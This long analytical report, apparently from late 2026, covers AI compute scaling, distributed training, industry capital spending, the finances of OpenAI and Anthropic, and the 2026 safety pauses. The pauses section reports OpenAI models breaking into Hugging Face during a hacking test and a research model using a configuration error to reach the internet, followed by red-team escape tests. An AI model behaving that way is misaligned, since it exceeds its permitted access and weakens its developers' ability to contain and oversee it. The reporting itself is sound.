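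The volume of data is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through a single 51.2-terabit-per-second switch, which caps a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But a developer can lay more fibre and use many switches at once. Epoch AI expects links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. These links would cost little compared with the chips.

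Developers already split some training runs between data centres. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra at more than one data centre, although it isn't clear how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across several clusters. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that they could work together on training.

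Much larger networks are possible in principle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to synchronise less often. The best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine their parameter changes into one update and all continue from the updated model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo's final performance as comparable to that of ordinary data parallelism.

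A newer version reduces the time that sites spend waiting for one another and lets the others continue if one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates the bandwidth that two data centres need to keep their chips busy 90% of the time, for a model with 5 billion parameters and one second of computation per step. Ordinary data parallelism needs 183 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3, or 0.75 if the updates are compressed to 4-bit numbers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, and the model matched one trained at a single site on standard language benchmarks.

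Some methods reduce communication further but may also reduce quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly different instead of synchronising them exactly. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them, but training becomes less stable if the copies drift too far apart.

A 12-billion-parameter model is tiny by frontier standards. By the 20-token rule, a compute-optimal dense model trained with Grok 4's compute would have about 2 trillion parameters. If the required bandwidth rises in proportion to parameter count, training that model across two sites would need about 73 terabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and about 1.2 with Decoupled DiLoCo. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the larger link, so methods like Decoupled DiLoCo matter more to developers without their own fibre.

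In a training project run by volunteers on home internet connections, sending one 8-bit gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take about three days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the compute in such projects is growing about 20-fold a year and that training at frontier scale this way is technically feasible. However, it concludes that these projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

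### How reinforcement learning changes this

Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which separate copies of the model can do without communicating. Generation accounts for at least a quarter of the FLOP in this stage and a larger share of the chip time.

A remote site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning needs only occasional updates to the model, and it sends back mostly text. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a one-terabit-per-second link can carry in eight seconds. Developers could therefore generate attempts on scattered or older chips and keep their best-connected clusters for updating the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* warns that the shift to reinforcement learning could make it harder for governments to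 track who is training frontier models.

A model writes each attempt at a task one token at a time, so more chips allow more attempts but don't finish a long one much sooner. If an attempt takes a million tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the attempt lasts nearly three hours. A developer that waits for the attempts to finish before each update then has time for only about 2,300 updates in an 8.6-month run. Developers can avoid some of this waiting by training on attempts from slightly older versions of the model, but those attempts are a less accurate guide to what the current version needs to learn.

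## Can spending keep growing fast enough?

The companies that build most AI data centres have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. With chips improving at their recent rate, the amount of computing power they can buy grows about 2.5-fold a year. For the whole industry's computing power to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, and the plans for 2027 fall well short of that.

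### What the trend would cost

A dollar buys more computing power every year, so spending can grow more slowly than compute. If compute has to grow by a factor of g each year and a dollar buys p times as much compute as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of g/p.

Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by their combined price, and found that it rose 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, spending must grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49) for compute to grow fourfold, and about 3.4-fold for compute to grow fivefold.

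Epoch AI suggests perhaps $1 trillion as a starting point for AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres) in 2027. It puts that at almost 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The shares in the table assume a constant world output of $110 trillion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's percentage.

| Growth in compute | Growth in spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
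|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year (recent chip sales) | 1.7× | $1 trillion (0.9%) | $1.7 trillion (1.5%) | $2.8 trillion (2.6%) |
| 4× a year | 2.7× | $1 trillion (0.9%) | $2.7 trillion (2.4%) | $7.2 trillion (6.6%) |
| 5× a year | 3.4× | $1 trillion (0.9%) | $3.4 trillion (3.1%) | $11.3 trillion (10%) |

One more year of fourfold growth would take spending to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

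These sums are for the whole industry and apply only once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, probably around 2028 or 2029. A single training run costs far less. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s costs about $4 million, including its share of the data centre. At that price, 100,000 of these chips cost $5.6 billion, or less than 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. As long as runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, fivefold yearly growth in training compute needs only 2.4 times as much hardware spending (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.49).

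The 1.49-fold annual improvement is an average over a very uneven period. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.36 to 1.66, so quadrupling compute in a year could require 2.4 to 2.9 times as much spending. The estimate uses peak speeds and constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, performance per dollar rose 1.45-fold a year.

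It also counts only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. But much of the rest depends on how much power the chips draw, and chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The cost of buildings and electricity per unit of computing power should therefore fall almost as fast as the cost of chips.

### What companies are spending

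Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are the largest builders. By Tom's Hardware's count, they invested about $410 billion in 2025, and after their first-quarter results they planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%.

Their plans have changed little since. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their late-October guidance to $720–740 billion. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity to it. The big increase came earlier, when Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

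The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, which would be about 1.4 times the 2026 total. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion, or about 1.6 times the 2026 total.

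SpaceX is the exception. It plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, after total investment of $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Adding SpaceX to both years raises the growth implied by Bank of America's estimate to about 1.8-fold. That is still much closer to the 70% trend (1.7-fold) than to the 2.7-fold growth needed for a fourfold rise in compute.

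If spending rises only 1.4-fold in 2027, as Fitzgerald's trillion implies, the computing power sold that year will only about double.

### Spending more than they earn

Until 2026 the largest builders could pay for their spending out of what their businesses earned. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

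Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon that quarter, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, according to Finance.ua. Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Epoch AI's trends projected that Alphabet's would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in late 2027, so both did so earlier than projected. Alphabet's quarter included a European fine and a large bill for chips it plans to sell, so its free cash flow may recover for a while.

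None of these companies is losing money. They pay for a server up front but count its cost against profits over several years, so a profitable company can run short of cash while it expands. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that negative free cash flow isn't necessarily bad, although it reduces a company's flexibility. It also means further growth depends on outside investors.

Those investors have provided a great deal of money so far. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Bank of America expects a cash shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, less than the companies borrowed in those nine months.

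The year after looks much harder to fund. Bank of America's figures imply operating cash flow of about $1 trillion in 2027. If that grows another 23%, it will reach $1.23 trillion in 2028. Raising capital expenditure by 70% again would take it to nearly $2 trillion, leaving a gap of about $750 billion. The $2.7 trillion needed for fourfold growth in compute would leave a gap of about $1.5 trillion, although other companies would cover some of it. So even the current trend would soon require several times as much outside money as the companies have ever raised in a year, unless AI makes their cash flow grow faster.

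### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the cloud companies' investment pays off only if customers like these can keep paying.

Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market prospectus. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited quarterly ones, so the 2025 figure should be audited and the 2026 figures probably aren't. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports, many based on unnamed sources.

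| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Prospectus, interim accounts |
| Anthropic's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | Prospectus, interim accounts |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Press reports on an investor presentation |
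| OpenAI's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | Conflicting press reports |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2027 (projected) | $40 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its operating expenses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The company blamed the loss mainly on compute it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. Its net loss is far larger but mostly involves no cash. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that $94 billion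 of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but only $70 billion of it falls due within 12 months. At the end of September the company had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic* (2026), its November listing and the private share sales alongside it raised another $107 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders. Anthropic could therefore meet the next year's commitments, but not the rest, even if its revenue stopped growing.

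OpenAI is in a weaker position, since customers cover less than half of its costs. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the lower figure for its operating loss, citing The Information. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the higher one, citing the Financial Times.

Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. Adding cash burn to revenue gives total spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, a 1.8-fold increase. So OpenAI seems to be planning for its spending to grow at about the industry's rate.

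The plan also depends on revenue that has recently stopped rising. In October OpenAI told investors that it expected annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still $50 billion two months later. If it stayed at that level throughout 2027 and OpenAI spent as planned, the company would burn about $95 billion instead of $40 billion. But two months is a short time, and Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion in a few days, which is more than the extra $55 billion OpenAI would burn.

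### How Anthropic financed its hardware

A developer doesn't need enough money to buy its hardware if it can persuade others to buy it and rent it to the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

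The larger part, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend much more than the installed hardware can secure.

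If Anthropic stops paying, Google's chip partner Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then cover most of what the lenders are still owed. Its guarantee goes up to $29 billion and applies to two of the three groups of loans:

| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
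| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that difference reflects the fact that A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth. An extra 2.75 points would roughly compensate a lender for a 2.75% chance each year of losing the whole loan, so the B lenders evidently thought default was possible but unlikely.

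The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Local developers build them, a cloud company called Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the five, Lake Mariner, lenders still charged 7.75% interest, perhaps because Google's guarantee starts only when the lease does, so it doesn't protect them if construction runs late.

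Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Much of the debt was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in spring 2026, so the lenders weren't simply reacting to its success. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of hardware by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that hardware would cost up to about $690 billion.

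This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer could borrow tens of billions of dollars in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that one could borrow hundreds of billions in a worse year. Only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9%, had no guarantee from a larger company, so most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom and Google at least as much as on Anthropic. Such guarantees get harder to give as deals grow. If Broadcom covered the same share of a $690 billion programme, it could owe $580 billion.

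The study also covers only one borrower, whose deals succeeded, and leaves out companies that tried to borrow and couldn't. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose to more than $47 billion by May, so nobody has yet had to test the guarantees or find out what used TPU racks sell for when many owners are selling at once.

### The case for a financial limit

Nesov argued in 2025 that funding limits would slow the scaling of training compute by about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. He put the cost of the most expensive training systems at $4–5 billion in 2024 and that of OpenAI's Abilene site at $22–28 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered only the first figure plausible, and only just. Once budgets stopped growing, compute could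 increase only as fast as performance per dollar, so by his figures its growth would fall from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49, it would take 19 years, which hardly changes the argument. Commenters on the essay suggested that Nvidia would have to give up its large profit margins if demand weakened, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, and only once. That equals less than three years of ordinary improvement. Another commenter, working from how many chips factories could produce, expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year, less than half the current pace.

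The condition has probably been partly met. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, up from less than $9 billion when it announced its infrastructure plan. A $140 billion system in 2028 looks affordable, since it would cost less than Amazon alone is investing in 2026. A $770 billion system would cost slightly more than the four largest builders together are investing in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined revenue of about $118 billion a year. If that doubled annually, it would pass $900 billion by the end of 2029 and might justify such a system, but OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn shows that growth could easily fall short.

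The 2030 price is also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year. If costs grew at that rate from Nesov's figure for Abilene, a leading supercomputer would cost about $330 billion in 2030.

Some investors worry about circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all supply Anthropic with chips or cloud services, were among the companies in line for $26 billion of its shares. Meta plans to sell $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which make its chips. Such arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is, and they concentrate risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large customer and the value of its Anthropic shares, and would have to pay out on its data-centre guarantees at the same time.

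The worry that AI developers depend on their suppliers for money applies less to Anthropic than to OpenAI. According to Anthropic's accounts, its customers paid $17 billion in one quarter, almost enough to cover its operating expenses, so it isn't relying on suppliers to stay in business. Most of the cash for its hardware also came from outside lenders. OpenAI needs investors to pay over half its costs.

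Investors could also become less willing to fund this spending. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results, the largest fall in its history. Growth had slowed in its search advertising, which helps pay for its data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%, and some prospective buyers cut their valuation of Anthropic to as little as $1.1 trillion, from up to $2 trillion a month earlier. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and nervous lenders charge higher interest.

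The sell-off hasn't reduced spending yet. Amazon and Alphabet kept their spending plans, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Two weeks after the fall in the Nasdaq 100, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had originally asked and completed the largest stock-market listing in history. The cloud businesses that rent out AI hardware are also growing, with Google's more than doubling its sales in a year and Microsoft's growing 48%. A longer slump would make spending harder to sustain, since the builders now need outside money every quarter.

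Even then, spending would fall slowly at first. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and contracts like these are hard to cancel.

If the industry's spending stayed at its 2026 level, the computing power sold each year would still grow by 49% annually because of better chips. The world's total is projected to be 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If no chips were retired, it would then grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029.

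## What would a slowdown, forced or chosen, do to AI progress?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons, for between 11 days and at least six weeks. Little evidence suggests that either bought less compute as a result. A lasting slowdown in compute growth would matter much more. By one estimate, it would delay AI that can do month-long software tasks by four to seven years. That estimate assumes that progress in algorithms also depends on compute, which is the main point in dispute.

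### The pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training for two weeks, as Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones.

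OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

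That same September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack would have been far worse with more capable agents. He wanted outside evaluators permanently inside each company, then agreed limits among developers in democratic countries, then a global agreement. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but didn't want to stop training.

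Altman and Musk supported him, but Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, did not. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. A few weeks earlier, he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

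On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

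Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small.

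Others doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the blogger accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

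### Did anyone buy less compute?

No public report seems to show OpenAI or Anthropic cancelling or postponing a chip order because of a pause. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said "No, not in the least" when asked whether the debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips. Broadcom supplies these chips, so Tan has a commercial reason to sound confident, and the company's shares fell 4.8% the same day.

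Spending plans are better evidence. The four largest data-centre builders updated their plans for 2026 in late October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, and the combined total barely changed. Anthropic still had its $895 billion of spending commitments.

Developers can still use their chips while a training run is delayed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research continued during the delay, and that Amodei expects this to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic can also use spare chips to serve customers, since it has been short of compute for them.

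A pause of this kind delays the growth of training compute without lowering its rate. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and each one starts six weeks late, the largest run on any given date is 17% smaller than it would have been without the delay, and the gap stays at that percentage. An 11-day delay makes it 5% smaller. The delayed run can also be better than the one it replaces. In six weeks, a fleet of chips that grows fourfold a year gains about 17% more computing power, and algorithms that improve threefold a year become about 14% more efficient. A developer that used both gains would train its model with a third more effective compute.

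Safety measures can use up compute even if development doesn't pause. Profile reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much compute as the models use. If a developer with a fixed number of chips had to monitor everything at that rate, it would have a sixth less compute for other work, about the same loss as a six-week delay, though it would more likely buy more chips.

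### What if compute grew more slowly for years?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a lasting slowdown. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

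In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The product A × C is effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, E:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More compute for experiments (E) speeds up progress, and λ sets by how much. Progress also gets harder as the algorithms (A) improve, because researchers find the easy ideas first, and β sets how much harder. If E keeps growing, the growth of A speeds up until A^β grows as fast as E^λ. From then on, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

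If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If ε, λ and β are constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year.

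The team estimates ε at 0.45 and takes 0.95 for λ/β from other research. With fourfold annual growth in compute, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to the real trend. With twofold growth, it doubles every 13.6 months.

To check whether ε is constant, the team compared models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in compute. If ε is constant, time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after the team adjusted for models that had too much or too little data for their size. The lines did level off slightly for the largest models, which suggests diminishing returns.

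For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025. In these, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The delays are measured against the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
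| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because models would cover more of the distance to them after 2028, during the slow period. The delays also depend on the shape of F. In the last row, a slight bend in the line more than triples the delay for one-week tasks. The Llama and Qwen data fit a slightly bent line a little better than a straight one.

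### How far to trust the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and its dates are already outdated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are nearer four months. This is also a problem for the theory, because the proof that ε is constant starts from the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates. The growth of time horizons has since sped up, but there is no sign that the growth of compute sped up to match.

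The model also leaves out researchers. It assumes that compute is what limits algorithmic progress, so hiring more people, or running more AI agents to do their work, wouldn't help. The team acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

They relax the assumption in an appendix, with a formula that gives researchers' labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still matters directly, and because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

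But the result changes a great deal if AI agents count as researchers. In the same formula, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would have no effect on the time horizon if research labour grew about 6.7-fold a year. Human staff could not plausibly grow that fast, but AI agents plausibly could, because a developer can copy software.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

If compute growth slowed, any algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on compute would continue. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, partly because they measure different things.

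The most widely used figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the pre-training compute language models needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year up to 2023. This leaves out post-training, where many of the recent gains have come from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training provides another threefold gain each year, for a total of ninefold.

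Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year by working backwards from time horizons, which reflect both kinds of improvement. Their 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37, so their result is consistent with nearly every other estimate, including the upper figure of sixfold that Genewein and colleagues cite.

One forum analysis gives much higher numbers. For each level of performance on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how quickly the requirement fell. The median result is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Results for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests the method is unreliable. Its overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

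The forum figures measure how little compute a developer needs to match what another model has already done. This is easier than advancing the frontier, because the follower knows the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one. Someone has to build the large model first, so these figures can't show how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. The estimates between threefold and ninefold are more relevant to that question.

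### Gains that depend on scale

Even threefold a year may be too high when compute grows slowly, because some improvements help little until training runs are large. One example is Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that training data should grow along with the model. Before they published it, developers had trained GPT-3 and the much larger Gopher on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

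The table uses the corrected scaling law to estimate how much that insight helped at different scales. It compares a developer that always trains on 300 billion tokens with one that splits its compute optimally between model size and training data.

| Compute with 300 billion tokens (FLOP) | Compute for the same loss with the best split (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.4 × 10²¹ | 1.07× |
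| 5 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 2.6 × 10²³ | 2× |
| 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 13× |

The discovery saved almost no compute at 10²² FLOP, where 300 billion tokens was already about the right amount of training data, but it saved more than 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher measuring algorithmic progress at the frontier would count this as a large improvement in method, but anyone whose runs had stayed small would have missed most of the gain.

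If many improvements work like this, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. Good ideas would also be harder to find, because small experiments can lead researchers to pick the wrong method, as Khatri and colleagues showed for reinforcement learning.

### Could automated research replace compute?

The opposite view is that AI systems will soon do so much research that progress could speed up even if compute growth doesn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow much faster than it ever has.

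There is some evidence that this has begun. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI's help, WPXI reports. But Anthropic's research spending also rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that AI labour helps when compute is growing fast, but much weaker evidence that it could replace compute.

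The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so most of it went to other work, such as experiments. An AI agent can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work still requires training models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself expects progress to speed up least in fields with slow or expensive experiments. It places computer science among the fields that would speed up most, which is reasonable for theory but less so for training large models.

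The agents also need chips to run on, so a developer has to choose between more agents and more experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says an AI system might one day design its own successor "given enough compute". In the company's scenario for full self-improvement, as Ojha summarises it in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the pace depends less on human researchers and more on compute. On this view, automation makes compute more of a bottleneck because human researchers no longer are one.

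How much a slowdown would affect progress depends largely on how well research labour can replace experimental compute. The formula in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix assumes that it can do so without limit. Under that formula, a developer that lost half of its experimental compute could make up for it with 41% more research labour, which is plausible if better researchers design more informative experiments and waste fewer runs. But the formula also implies that a developer that lost 99.9% of its experimental compute could progress as fast as before with 30 times the labour, which is hard to believe. Labour can probably replace compute only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is. Ho and Whitfill discuss this question in a 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

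### Three years at fivefold and at twofold growth

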